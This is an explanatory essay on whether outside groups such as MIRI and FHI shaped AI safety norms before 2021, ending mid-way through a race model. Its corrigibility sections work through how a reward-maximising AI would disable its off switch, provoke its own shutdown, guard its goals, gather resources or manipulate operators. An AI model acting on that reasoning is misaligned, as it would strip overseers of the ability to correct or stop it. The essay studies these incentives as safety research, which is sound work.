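# AI safety norms before safety-focused frontier labs: what outsiders achieved, 2000 to 2020

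## What would it mean for outsiders to set a safety norm?

An AI safety norm is a shared expectation about how companies and laboratories should develop artificial intelligence, which they feel some pressure to meet. Between 2000 and 2020, most of the people who argued for such norms worked at small non-profits and one Oxford research institute. They mainly feared superintelligence, an AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, and especially one whose goals did not match what people intend or value. Researchers now call the work of making those goals match "alignment". These outsiders could write, hold conferences and give grants, but they did not build AI themselves. Can people in that position set safety norms for an industry if nobody who runs it shares their concern?

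The years from 2000 to 2020 look like a test of what outsiders, the people and organizations who tried to shape AI development without building leading systems, could achieve. Anthropic, which describes itself as an AI safety and research company, dates its founding to the beginning of 2021. It became a frontier lab, a developer of the most capable AI systems of its time, and its leaders gave the risk of catastrophe as a main reason for how they worked. Another developer that took up a safety practice after 2021 might have been following a competitor's example. That explanation is mostly missing for the earlier period, so changes in developers' behavior are easier to trace to outsiders.

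The answer still matters to people choosing where to work. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) makes the case for building large models. It argues that many serious safety problems may appear only in systems near human level, that some safety methods work only on large models, and that only people with access to such models could produce convincing evidence of danger. It concludes that safety research needs an institution that can work with large models and is willing to put safety first, but admits that such an institution might speed up the technology it worries about. The argument is more about research than norms, and Anthropic has an interest in its conclusion.

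Others have recently moved the opposite way. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) argued that competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety, and gave this as the reason for moving to METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. A month later, the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio (2026) appealed to the labs' employees in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. If competition does override good intentions inside the companies, outsiders will have to set the norms, as they have tried to do before.

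### The outsiders and the builders

The oldest of the outsider groups, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, began with the aim of building AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded it in 2000 to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. By its own account, Yudkowsky realised within about three years that aligning such an AI with human values would be a problem, and the group turned most of its research to that. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013.

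The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005 to study large questions about humanity's future. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, recalls that FHI had three salaried researchers besides the director in its first years, and that AI became a main subject only around 2011. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) held its launch event at MIT in May 2014. In these years it mainly brought people together, and participants at its 2017 conference in California agreed on the twenty-three statements known as the Asilomar AI Principles.

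DeepMind and OpenAI are the two builders that matter most here. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. In *From unlikely start-up to major scientific organisation*, Hassabis (2019) described its mission as "understanding and recreating intelligence itself". OpenAI (2015) introduced itself as a non-profit, backed by $1 billion in pledges, that would develop AI to benefit humanity as a whole. Both hoped to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do most intellectual tasks that people can do. Google Brain, Google's in-house research team, was a third large developer of the period.

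The main dates, most of which appear in the online *Timeline of AI safety*, are these:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2000 | Yudkowsky and the Atkinses found the Singularity Institute, later MIRI |
| 2005 | Bostrom founds FHI |
| 2010 | Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman found DeepMind |
| January 2014 | Google announces that it has bought DeepMind |
| May 2014 | FLI launches |
| Summer 2014 | Bostrom publishes the book *Superintelligence* |
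| January 2015 | FLI holds a conference on the future of AI in Puerto Rico |
| December 2015 | OpenAI announces its founding |
| June 2016 | Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four co-authors publish *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a research agenda |
| January 2017 | FLI holds the Asilomar conference |
| April 2018 | OpenAI publishes a charter on how it will approach AGI |
| February 2019 | OpenAI unveils the language model GPT-2 and holds back the full version |
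| May 2020 | OpenAI presents GPT-3, a much more capable successor |
| Early 2021 | Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and others who had left OpenAI found Anthropic |

### Four levels of adoption

The three outsider groups have judged their own work differently. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) closed in April 2024 and left a notice on its website saying that leading AI labs and government agencies now pursue topics that once barely survived at the margins of one philosophy department. The Future of Life Institute's (FLI) *Our history* lists the Asilomar principles among the "earliest and most influential" of their kind. MIRI says that its efforts "failed to prevent the current emergency". These verdicts are compatible because FHI was describing what people study, FLI the standing of a document, and MIRI the danger that remains.

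Safety norms can be compared by how far each has advanced. There are four levels, which the history of the seat belt can illustrate.

1. Discussed. Surgeons and engineers argue that every car should have seat belts, and carmakers join in the argument.
2. Endorsed in words. The head of a car company says in public that belts save lives. Its cars still leave the factory without them.
3. Followed in practice. The company fits belts to every car, although nothing would happen to it if it stopped.
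4. Binding, with a cost for breach. The law forbids the sale of a car without belts, and a company that sells one pays a fine.

A norm need not move through the levels in order. A company may fit seat belts for years without mentioning them, and a legislature may act while the whole industry objects. Different developers can also be at different levels at the same time. A norm is at level 4 if breaking it brings a real penalty, so a contract can qualify, but a statute that nobody enforces does not.

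The gap between levels 2 and 3 deserves the most scrutiny. A company can sign a statement in an afternoon, but fitting the belts adds to the cost of every car, and a rival that leaves them out can charge less. Even at level 3, a company may keep up a practice only while it stays cheap.

A norm's level also does not show who established it. The carmaker may have fitted seat belts because the surgeons persuaded it, because buyers asked for them, or because its chief engineer had been in a crash. Saying that outsiders set a norm therefore means both that developers adopted it to some level and that they would not have done so, or not as soon, without the outsiders.

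### How small the field was

For most of the period there were very few people to do the persuading. Sebastian Farquhar estimated the field's size in the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), counting the budgets of organisations explicitly trying to reduce the risk of human extinction or comparable catastrophe from superintelligence. They spent $1.75 million in 2014, almost all at MIRI and FHI. The total rose to $3.28 million in 2015 and $6.56 million in 2016, by which time more than fifty organisations had some programme of this kind.

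The breakdown by sector in the Centre for Effective Altruism's forum repost of the article puts safety spending by AI companies at nothing in 2014, $0.70 million in 2015 and $1.60 million in 2016. Three-quarters of the money in 2016 was therefore still outside industry. Most of the total went on technical research. The work closest to norm-setting got much less, with $1.50 million for strategy, which included guidance for policymakers, and $0.17 million for outreach. Farquhar thought there was little outreach because the organisations were afraid of framing the issue badly.

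Headcounts were also low. At the end of 2016, MIRI had the largest research group, with seven research fellows. DeepMind probably had the equivalent of three to four full-time safety researchers, most of whom had just arrived. Farquhar put OpenAI and Google Brain at roughly 0.5 to 1.5, though it is unclear whether that figure is for each company or for both combined. Either way, the three developers had at most about seven full-time safety researchers among them.

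Farquhar attached a long list of caveats to these numbers, and some of them change what the numbers mean:

- The count covers people who thought of themselves as working on AI safety. It leaves out computer scientists who worked on related problems, such as verifying or auditing software, for other reasons. It also leaves out near-term AI policy.
- The industry figures are very rough. Farquhar talked to researchers inside and outside the companies, estimated how much of their time went on safety, and multiplied by $300,000 a head. At that rate the $1.60 million for 2016 stands for a little over five researcher-years.
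- A researcher who moved from a non-profit to OpenAI became about ten times as expensive in this model without necessarily doing more. Several key people made moves of that sort, so spending probably grew faster than effort did.
- The DeepMind headcount rests on anecdotes about hiring, which the company had not confirmed.

FLI, whose grants are part of the count, also paid for the research project behind the article. Even doubling every figure would leave the field tiny next to the industry it hoped to influence. AI Impacts' *Funding of AI Research* gives a provisional figure of about $5 billion for investors' equity deals with AI start-ups in 2016, more than 700 times the safety total. Money that start-ups raise is not the same as money spent on research, so the ratio is only a guide to scale. In May 2021, Anthropic (2021) announced that its first large funding round had raised $124 million,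 about nineteen times what the whole safety field had spent in 2016.

If the outsiders changed little, the reason may be that outsiders cannot set norms, or that a few dozen people with a few million dollars cannot, whether they are outsiders or insiders. It is hard to tell which, because there was no larger group of outsiders before 2021 to compare them with.

### What a clean test would need

A clean test of outsiders' influence would need builders who were indifferent to catastrophic risk. When developers who already worry about it adopt a norm, it is hard to say whether the outsiders' arguments or the founders' own convictions led them to do so. The actual builders were not indifferent. Hassabis gave a talk at FHI's first conference on AI in January 2011, as Sandberg records, and OpenAI's founding announcement mentioned the damage that human-level AI could do "if built or used incorrectly".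 The key researchers whose salaries complicate Farquhar's totals had also left MIRI, FHI and FLI for DeepMind and OpenAI. If they brought a norm with them, it is difficult to credit it to either the outsiders or the companies.

The outsiders would also have to ask for something specific, such as letting an outside team examine a system before release and publishing what the team finds. A company either does these things or doesn't, but nobody can show that it broke a promise to be careful. If the request is vague, every developer can claim to comply, and the outsiders can count that as success.

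The systems would also have to be dangerous enough for the request to constrain their developers. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) describes most AI systems of the deep learning era as narrow. Developers trained one model to recognise images and another to play Go, and single models began to handle many tasks only with large language models such as GPT-3. A rule about when to halt work on a superintelligence doesn't require the makers of a Go program to change anything, so their agreement to it is weak evidence of what they would do if it kept them from releasing a product.

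Some people thought the field should settle safety norms early. In 2019 Connor Leahy replicated GPT-2, which OpenAI was then withholding, and decided not to release his replica after talking with OpenAI staff and with Buck Shlegeris of MIRI. The *Timeline of AI safety* quotes his explanation that a really dangerous system would arrive sooner or later, and that the field had to have "commonly accepted safety norms" in place by then. Shlegeris, an outsider, had helped to bring about this act of restraint, but Leahy did not run a leading lab, and OpenAI, which was itself building these models, was arguing on the same side.

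The last requirement is time, and outsiders had little of it. The Puerto Rico conference took place six years before Anthropic was founded, and the Asilomar conference four years before. Even grant money moved slowly. Farquhar assumed that researchers with FLI grants from 2015 spent none of the money that year, 37% in 2016, 31% in 2017 and the rest later. Companies probably take longer to change their habits than universities take to spend a grant. Studying a longer period does not solve the problem, because after 2021 any late effect of the outsiders' work is mixed with the influence of a safety-minded competitor.

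Under these conditions, the best evidence that outsiders had set a norm would be an AI company with no earlier interest in catastrophic risk adopting a burdensome practice after outsiders asked for it, and keeping it while a rival gained by refusing. Dated records would have to connect the request to the change, since the company might have acted to please its customers or its lawyers. A law would also count if outsiders had persuaded legislators to pass it and it made developers do something they would otherwise have skipped.

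The claim that outsiders set a norm would be weaker if AI developers signed their statements and carried on as before, or if the only companies to change were those whose founders had been worried from the start. A developer that dropped a promise as soon as it became burdensome would be stronger evidence against the claim than one that ignored a rule about superintelligence in 2017, since the latter may have had no occasion to apply the rule.

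Outsiders' influence is hard to classify when it leads someone to found a lab. Suppose someone starts a lab because of outsiders' warnings and runs it more carefully than its rivals run theirs. The outsiders have then changed how at least one company builds AI, but they did so by producing a safety-minded builder, and the question is what outsiders can achieve without such builders. They may also have added another competitor to the race.

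## What did MIRI get AI researchers to take seriously?

Scientists worried about machines that pursue the wrong goal long before MIRI existed. By 1960, checkers programs could learn to beat their own programmers after 10 to 20 hours of practice. Norbert Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, warned that people might not know when to turn such a machine off until it was too late. He wrote that they had better be sure beforehand that its purpose was "the purpose which we really desire". One of his examples was a bottle factory programmed for maximum output. The owner goes bankrupt, with a warehouse full of bottles nobody will buy, before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

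The statistician I. J. Good was more eager, claiming at the start of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

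### From building AI to the danger of building it wrongly

The Singularity Institute, as MIRI was called until 2013, started out closer to Good's position than to Wiener's. Ten weeks before its founding in July 2000, Yudkowsky released a version of "Coding a Transhuman AI", a paper listed in Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Until 2006, the institute stated its mission on tax forms as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", according to the *Timeline of AI safety*.

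*Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, which Yudkowsky published in June 2001, used "Friendly" as a technical term and described the goals and mental architecture that would make an AI benevolent. According to Burden et al., Yudkowsky expected the first self-improving AI to gain almost absolute physical power, so people's safety would depend on how it chose to use that power. The proposed design made becoming friendlier the AI's main goal and let it correct its idea of friendliness as it learned.

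Yudkowsky had seen the alignment problem by about 2003, but Burden et al. find it unclear when the institute stopped trying to hasten advanced AI. The institute's tax forms suggest that it still aimed to build such AI some years after the first worries arose. Yudkowsky has since called most of what he wrote before 2002 obsolete.

### Why a harmless goal might not be safe

The institute's case rested on the idea that an AI could be dangerous without any malice in its design. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro gave the clearest version of this argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007; published in conference proceedings in 2008). He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would develop the same few tendencies unless their designers counteracted them.

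In Omohundro (2009), *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a talk to AGI researchers, the argument starts from a system that takes whatever actions are most likely to achieve its goal:

1. Better algorithms would help the system for the rest of its existence, so it has a strong reason to improve itself.
2. A system with inconsistent preferences wastes resources. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles. As the system removes such flaws, it comes to act like an expected-utility maximiser, which scores every outcome and picks the action with the highest average score.
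3. A change of goal would turn all its later efforts to some other end, so the system protects its present goal. A book-loving agent altered to burn books would work against everything it had valued.
4. A system that somebody has switched off achieves nothing, so it resists being switched off.
5. More space, time, energy and matter help with nearly any goal, and most goals contain no reason to care who loses them.

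Omohundro applied this to a chess robot, which would act "like a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". He allowed for exceptions. For instance, an agent might add a desire for revenge to its goals to deter enemies who knew of it.

The second step is the weakest. Burden et al. point out that people are the most generally intelligent species known and do not obviously maximise anything, so human-level intelligence doesn't require maximising something. Omohundro argued that a system able to inspect and rewrite itself would remove weaknesses that evolution has left in people. The disagreement is about how far a real AI would go in correcting its own preferences.

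If an AI will defend whatever goal it has, its makers need to get the goal right, but the institute argued that human values are very hard to state. Yudkowsky proposed that a powerful AI should carry out what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster" and had grown further together, wherever their wishes agreed. He called this "coherent extrapolated volition". Burden et al. note that the proposal doesn't specify how much agreement is enough. They read it as a design philosophy, since nobody could have built a system from it.

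### The off switch

Simple arithmetic shows why a maximiser, which always picks the option with the highest expected score, would interfere with its off switch. Suppose a chess robot scores one point for each game it wins and expects to win 100 more games if it keeps running, but there is a 30% chance that its operators will switch it off before it plays any of them. If it leaves the switch alone, it can expect 0.7 × 100 = 70 points. If it disables the switch, it loses the time it needs to win five games, but nobody can then stop it, so it can expect 95 points.

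It would do so as long as that meant giving up fewer than 30 games. Even if the chance of a shutdown were only 1%, it would do so as long as that meant giving up less than one game.

The obvious repair is to award points for shutting down when told to. But the robot could then earn those points by getting itself switched off. Suppose it can provoke its operators by misbehaving, which raises the chance of a shutdown to 90% and costs it five wins if they leave it running. Its expected scores are:

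| Points for shutting down | Leave the switch alone | Disable the switch | Provoke the operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 95 | 9.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 95 | 99.5 |
| 150 | 115 | 95 | 144.5 |

The robot disables the switch if it gets no reward for being shut down, and provokes a shutdown if the reward is too large. It behaves well when the reward is 100 points, which is what it would expect to earn by playing on. The reward can differ somewhat from 100 only because the robot loses five games by interfering. The fewer games it would lose, the closer the reward has to be to 100.

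Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, proved a general version of this result. Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein and Yudkowsky worked at MIRI, and their co-author Stuart Armstrong at FHI. They called an AI "corrigible" if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it, and used a shutdown button as a small test case. They wanted a scoring rule for the AI that would meet five requirements:

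- The AI shuts down when someone presses the button.
- It gains nothing by preventing a press.
- It gains nothing by causing one.
- Any further AI systems it builds obey the button too.
- In all other respects it pursues its normal goal.

A fixed reward of 100 points stops working when the robot's prospects change. If it finds weaker opponents and expects 200 wins, it again has a reason to resist shutdown. The researchers therefore tested a method that Armstrong (2010) had proposed in *Utility indifference*, which keeps adjusting the reward so that the AI always expects the same score whether or not anyone presses the button. Such an AI shuts down when told, and it won't give up even a tiny part of its score to make a press more or less likely.

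The method fails in other ways. In one of the paper's examples, an AI scores 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it just watches the toss, its expected score is 5. If it first builds an arm that will press its own shutdown button on tails, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so its expected score without a press is 10. The adjustment then gives it the same 10 when the arm does press the button. The AI therefore builds the arm, as if being shut down after tails could prevent tails. An AI that could not reach its own button might do something destructive to get people to press it.

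The other failure concerns what the AI builds. If it writes software to run heavy construction machinery, it will make no effort to ensure the machines stop on command, because the adjustment makes up for anything it would lose at shutdown. Soares and colleagues thought the coin problem might be fixable but found this one harder. An AI that puts effort into keeping its button working puts less into its normal goal, so the fourth and fifth requirements conflict. They also could not say what a safe shutdown would be for an AI halfway through putting up a building.

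They also rejected simply penalising deception, because the AI would still have a reason to search for ways of misleading people that the definition of deception had missed. They compared this to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster whose design would burn the bread. They concluded that the problem was "wide-open".

Philosophers still argue about the shutdown problem. In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein (2024) defended building AI whose goal is to be shut down, and judged the danger that it would manipulate people into shutting it down to be less serious than the 2015 paper had suggested.

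### The research agenda of 2014

The shutdown button was one small part of a technical research agenda that Soares and Fallenstein wrote for MIRI in 2014. Much of the agenda was about building agents that reason reliably. This included how a machine should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it has no time to prove, and how it can trust a successor more intelligent than itself when it can't predict what that successor will do. The agenda also covered designs that tolerate their makers' mistakes, including corrigibility, and ways for a machine to learn what people value.

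MIRI approached AI safety through mathematics and logic. The EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* quotes MIRI's mission as giving the designers of general-purpose AI "formal tools" that would make their systems safer and more reliable. MIRI says that between 2013 and 2018 it ran a series of workshops on the foundational problems involved and paid for groups around the world to hold their own.

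### How AI researchers responded

The profession's first organised response came in 2008, before most of this work. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), set up a panel on the long-term future of AI. AAAI asked it to consider, among other things, guidelines for research and policies that might constrain autonomous systems. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists twenty-five participants, including Andrew Ng, who later co-founded Google Brain, but nobody from the Singularity Institute or FHI.

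The panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had debated the risks of recombinant DNA in 1975. The organisers liked the parallel but thought the two cases were very different. The biologists had met during a moratorium on fast-moving experiments, whereas AI researchers were openly disappointed by their field's slow progress.

*AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, the interim report published that August (Horvitz and Selman, 2009), described "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and a large-scale loss of control. The subgroup on these questions wanted scientists to tell the public how unlikely the radical outcomes were and to turn attention to nearer problems. It still saw value in research on how to check the range of behaviours a complex system might show, and some members wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion".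 The report discusses Ray Kurzweil, the best-known forecaster of a technological singularity, and Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. It does not mention Yudkowsky or Omohundro, and it proposes no guidelines for developers.

Omohundro got a more hostile reception in person. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) recalls that he expected audiences to agree there was a problem and start designing safe systems, but some listeners stood up, red in the face, and screamed. Others were merely unimpressed. In *Is AI scary?*, a post on a university lab's blog written after many months of work on an AI algorithm, Dechter (2013) was "not remotely worried".

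The warnings had more success with the field's dominant textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, which was used at 1,200 universities. MIRI's *Russell and Norvig on Friendly AI* (2013) quotes the textbook's section on ethics and risk at length. That section gave most risks, such as unemployment, a paragraph or two each, but devoted three and a half pages to the possibility that AI might end the human race. It cited Omohundro's warning about the chess program and Yudkowsky's argument that friendliness must be designed in from the start.

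The textbook also gives examples of badly chosen values. An AI told to minimise human suffering might decide to kill everyone, since people will always find some way to suffer. If someone had built a powerful AI in 1800 and fixed its morals at the standard of the day, it would now be fighting to bring back slavery. The textbook is the best evidence that MIRI itself had an effect, because it names Yudkowsky and because two leading AI researchers chose to teach the argument to students.

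Russell also organised a panel on the impacts of AI at a major AI conference in 2013. Anders Sandberg of FHI spoke there alongside Sebastian Thrun, who had been on the AAAI panel.

By about 2014 many more AI researchers were concerned, though MIRI's arguments may not have been the main reason. In his slides *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalls that in 2009 the warnings came from outside the field and seemed alarmist. He attributes the later change of mind to a series of events, above all that machines had finally begun to see and hear. Outsiders had supplied the arguments, but researchers apparently needed to see progress in AI before they took them seriously. Selman also uses some of MIRI's vocabulary, including the phrase "Friendly AI by design", which he attributes to Russell.

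Loss of control was also one of eighteen topics suggested for a century-long study of AI at Stanford. *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014) describes how the AAAI panel led to the study. Horvitz wanted people to study loss of control whether or not the fears were justified, and expected delays in deploying useful AI to remain the larger problem.

### Was the work too far from machine learning?

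Critics could accept MIRI's worry and still doubt its methods. Burden et al. describe work on catastrophic AI risk before 2014 as largely theoretical. It was usually about an ideal agent with an explicit list of values, but from 2012 the biggest advances in AI came from neural networks, which learn from large numbers of examples. Nobody writes out the values of such a network, and researchers can't tell from a theorem about ideal agents what to measure in one. The contrast is limited, though, because many learning systems do maximise a reward, which is close to what MIRI assumed.

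Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, thought the institute's aim was unsafe. The post *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 1* gives his view that any AGI set to maximise a supposedly Friendly goal would be extraordinarily dangerous, because a mistake in that goal would leave its makers with the machine they feared.

The corrigibility paper contains much of MIRI's answer to the criticism that its work was too remote from existing AI. Soares and colleagues expected their framework to look nothing like the one researchers would eventually use. They studied the shutdown button because it was simple enough to show clearly where a bad incentive comes from. They thought experiments on the AI of 2015 would not have helped, because a programmer who found a bug could just stop the system and change it. The problem arises only once a system is capable of planning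 to disable the button, and by then it may be able to resist or deceive the people studying it.

That is a good reason for starting early, but a weaker defence of the method, because lessons from a three-step model may not carry over to a trained network. MIRI added a more engineering-heavy line of research in 2017, when its leaders began to think smarter-than-human AI might arrive fairly soon. By 2020 they doubted that their existing research would produce useful results in time. Outside researchers had little chance to judge the later work because MIRI stopped publishing most of its results in 2018.

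### What MIRI asked builders to do

MIRI also wanted developers to work differently. Its early recommendations, the *SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, drew on Yudkowsky's 2001 paper. By 2015 MIRI was demanding that developers understand how to keep an AI correctable before they built a generally intelligent one. The paper "Corrigibility" says that failure to produce corrigible agents "seems like sufficient reason to give up on a project".

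In its early years the institute did not want governments to enforce any of this. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003), Hibbard objected that the institute had ignored politics, and quoted Yudkowsky's prediction that any rules Congress adopted would be "completely unworkable". The institute also thought regulation unnecessary, since it expected the most advanced projects to tend towards Friendliness anyway. It relied instead on builders who cared about safety. When Hibbard pressed the point, Yudkowsky challenged him to name one specific, enforceable regulation that would help. Hibbard replied in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (2003) that unsafe AI was very likely without regulation.

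Ben Goertzel, who was trying to build AGI, was close to MIRI and had enjoyed its annual Singularity Summits, but he considered its position and rejected it. In a 2010 essay on the website of IEET, a technology-ethics institute, he described what he called MIRI's "Scary Idea", that anyone who succeeded in building advanced AGI would very probably end the human race by accident. As he understood it, builders could avoid this only with a design that they could prove to be Friendly. Goertzel agreed that AGI carried significant risks but rejected the argument's premises. He also complained that MIRI had never set out the full argument in one place, and he objected that a mathematical proof applies to the real world only if its assumptions hold there.

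By the end of 2015, no leading developer had held back its work to wait for a solution to the shutdown problem, or publicly given up a project because it could not produce a corrigible AI. MIRI's arguments had reached level 1, discussion. A few researchers, such as Russell, had gone further and endorsed designing for safety, but the rule that builders should "solve safety first" had not got beyond discussion. That rule had hardly been tested, because companies could still switch off every system they had.

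AI developers were more willing to take up MIRI's research than to change their plans. In 2016 Laurent Orseau of DeepMind, whose founders already knew people at MIRI, worked with Armstrong to extend the indifference idea to systems that make a long series of decisions. Only MIRI itself had changed its plans as it recommended, by putting aside its project to build a self-improving AI.

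## What did the Future of Humanity Institute add?

FHI shared most of MIRI's worries about AI, and the two groups often worked together, as on the corrigibility paper. Yudkowsky also spoke at FHI's 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks. But FHI was part of Oxford University, which helped it reach politicians, insurers and technology executives. Bostrom, its director, wrote a bestseller that proposed a norm for AI developers. He also helped devise a mathematical model of why developers might ignore that norm.

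### An Oxford address

FHI began with money from James Martin, an IT entrepreneur turned futurist. According to Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, Martin gave Oxford over £70 million in 2005, then the largest gift in the university's history, and a small part of it funded Bostrom's institute. Sandberg puts FHI's share at £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012.

In its first years FHI worked mainly on the ethics of human enhancement, partly because an EU grant paid for it. Bostrom started a book on threats to humanity's survival in 2009, and the chapter on AI grew until it became the whole book. An early manuscript circulated at the January 2011 conference where Hassabis spoke, so he could have read the argument three years before Bostrom published it. FHI hired two technical safety researchers, Armstrong and Daniel Dewey, in 2011 and 2012. In 2013 Stuart Russell gave the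 keynote at an FHI conference on the philosophy and theory of AI.

People outside computer science were willing to listen to FHI, an Oxford institute. The reinsurance company Amlin paid FHI £0.9 million to study the risks that arise when everyone in an industry relies on the same models. Bostrom briefed a United Nations committee in October 2015, and eight FHI researchers were invited to speak to the UK parliament.

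FHI's Oxford affiliation mattered less to AI researchers. The AAAI panel that met in 2009 included no FHI staff, although the institute was already about four years old. Sandberg recalls that AI practitioners doubted whether AI safety contained any real science, and that FHI's members responded by publishing at the practitioners' own conferences. Oxford's philosophers may have been even harder to impress. An academic from another department told Ough that the philosophers "didn't have much regard for" FHI.

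Belonging to Oxford eventually became a burden for FHI. It had about 40 staff at its peak, shortly before the pandemic, and in 2018 it won £13.3 million from Open Philanthropy, a US grant-maker co-founded by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. But the philosophy faculty froze FHI's hiring and fundraising in 2020, and its AI governance team left the university the next year to become an independent centre. FHI's staff blamed bureaucracy for its closure in 2024, and counted 308 emails to get one small grant paid into their account. Sandberg concedes that FHI neglected university politics. When Owen Cotton-Barratt, a senior researcher, resigned in 2021, he criticised Bostrom for putting his own research ahead of FHI's relations with Oxford.

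### What *Superintelligence* argued

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) gathered arguments that he, Yudkowsky and Omohundro had been making for years. Bostrom expected AI to go from human level to far beyond it, probably within a few years and possibly within hours. A single project might then get so far ahead of the rest that it could impose its goals on the world.

Those goals might be terrible. According to Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis", any level of intelligence can go with any goal, so an AI would not become kinder as it became cleverer. He also took up Omohundro's argument that nearly any goal gives an AI reasons to protect itself and gather resources, and called this "instrumental convergence".

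Bostrom's best-known example is an AI told to make as many paperclips as possible. It turns the Earth into a paperclip factory and stops anyone from interfering, since interference would mean fewer paperclips. Burden et al. explain that asking for exactly one million paperclips doesn't solve the problem. The AI can never be completely certain that it has counted correctly, so it keeps counting and turns the planet into a machine for checking the total.

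*Superintelligence 28*, a post for an online reading group, summarises the book's part on collaboration, where Bostrom also proposed a "common good principle" for developers. Under this principle, they should build superintelligence "only for the benefit of all of humanity" and in line with widely shared ethical ideals.

Bostrom wanted people to agree on this early, while nobody knew who would gain from breaking it. The drawback was that few people yet thought the matter important. A speaker quoted by the Future of Life Institute similarly argued that the expectation should be in place before anyone had "a very strong, selfish interest in flouting it". Participants at the Asilomar conference adopted a very similar principle in 2017.

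The principle is easy to endorse because it is vague. It doesn't define "benefit" or assign anyone to judge whether a developer has complied. A company that wanted to profit from superintelligence could argue that its products benefited everyone.

### How AI researchers received the book

The book sold more than 250,000 copies, and Elon Musk and Sam Altman, who later co-founded OpenAI, both praised it in public. AI researchers were less united. Davis (2014), in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, called its opening chapters the best survey of the routes to superhuman intelligence that he had seen, and rejected most of the rest. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, had three main objections:

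- Bostrom treated intelligence as a single quantity that could grow almost without limit. Davis argued that a machine ten times as fast saves time but can't do anything that a slower one couldn't do eventually.
- More intelligence need not bring more power. Brains grew a great deal before humans appeared, without giving any animal control of the planet. Davis suggested that a superintelligence might stand to a person as an elephant does to a mouse.
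- Teaching a machine ethics should be one of the easier problems in AI. A machine clever enough to manipulate people would already have to understand their morals, and Davis saw no great difficulty in getting it to follow them. He proposed giving it a list of admirable dead people and telling it to do nothing that most of them would have seriously disapproved of.

*Davis on AI capability and motivation*, MIRI's reply to the review, objected that Davis had overstated Bostrom's claims. Bostrom had never said, for instance, that intelligence could be infinite or that building it would be easy.

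The third objection is central to the disagreement. If the orthogonality thesis is right, an AI could know exactly what the admirable dead would have condemned and use that knowledge only to avoid getting caught. Davis assumed that a machine that understood the instruction would also obey it, but the designers would still have to make it obey.

He also thought off switches were simple. Engineers could seal a device inside the robot, out of its reach, that cut the power or set off a small grenade. This would stop a robot from disabling its switch, but the operators would still have to know when to use it, and an AI skilled at manipulation might keep them from ever wanting to.

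Davis nevertheless accepted that general AI could be dangerous. He did not object to restrictions, modeled on the 1975 guidelines for recombinant DNA, that would stop research far short of human intelligence. That norm is stricter than Bostrom's common good principle, although Davis did not expect it to affect anyone's work in the foreseeable future.

Others were unconvinced for different reasons. Miles Brundage, who joined FHI in 2016, found the book's arguments for a rapid takeover by one project provocative but wrote that it "hardly settles the issue". The AI researcher Yorick Wilks (2019) argued that science fiction had helped motivate the book.

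### A race between teams

Bostrom warned in the book that competing projects might all sacrifice safety for a better chance of winning. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman had already built a simple model of this risk in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013).

Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

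A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Each team chooses the safety level that is best for it, given what the others do.

Suppose there are two teams, both know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by *D*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the other team can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just under *s* − *D*. Winning in this way is worth about *s* − *D* to the trailing team, because that is its chance of avoiding a disaster. Losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*), the leader's chance of success multiplied by the value of a rival's success. The trailing team has no preference between the two when

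*s* − *D* = *s*(1 − *e*), which gives *s* = *D*/*e*.

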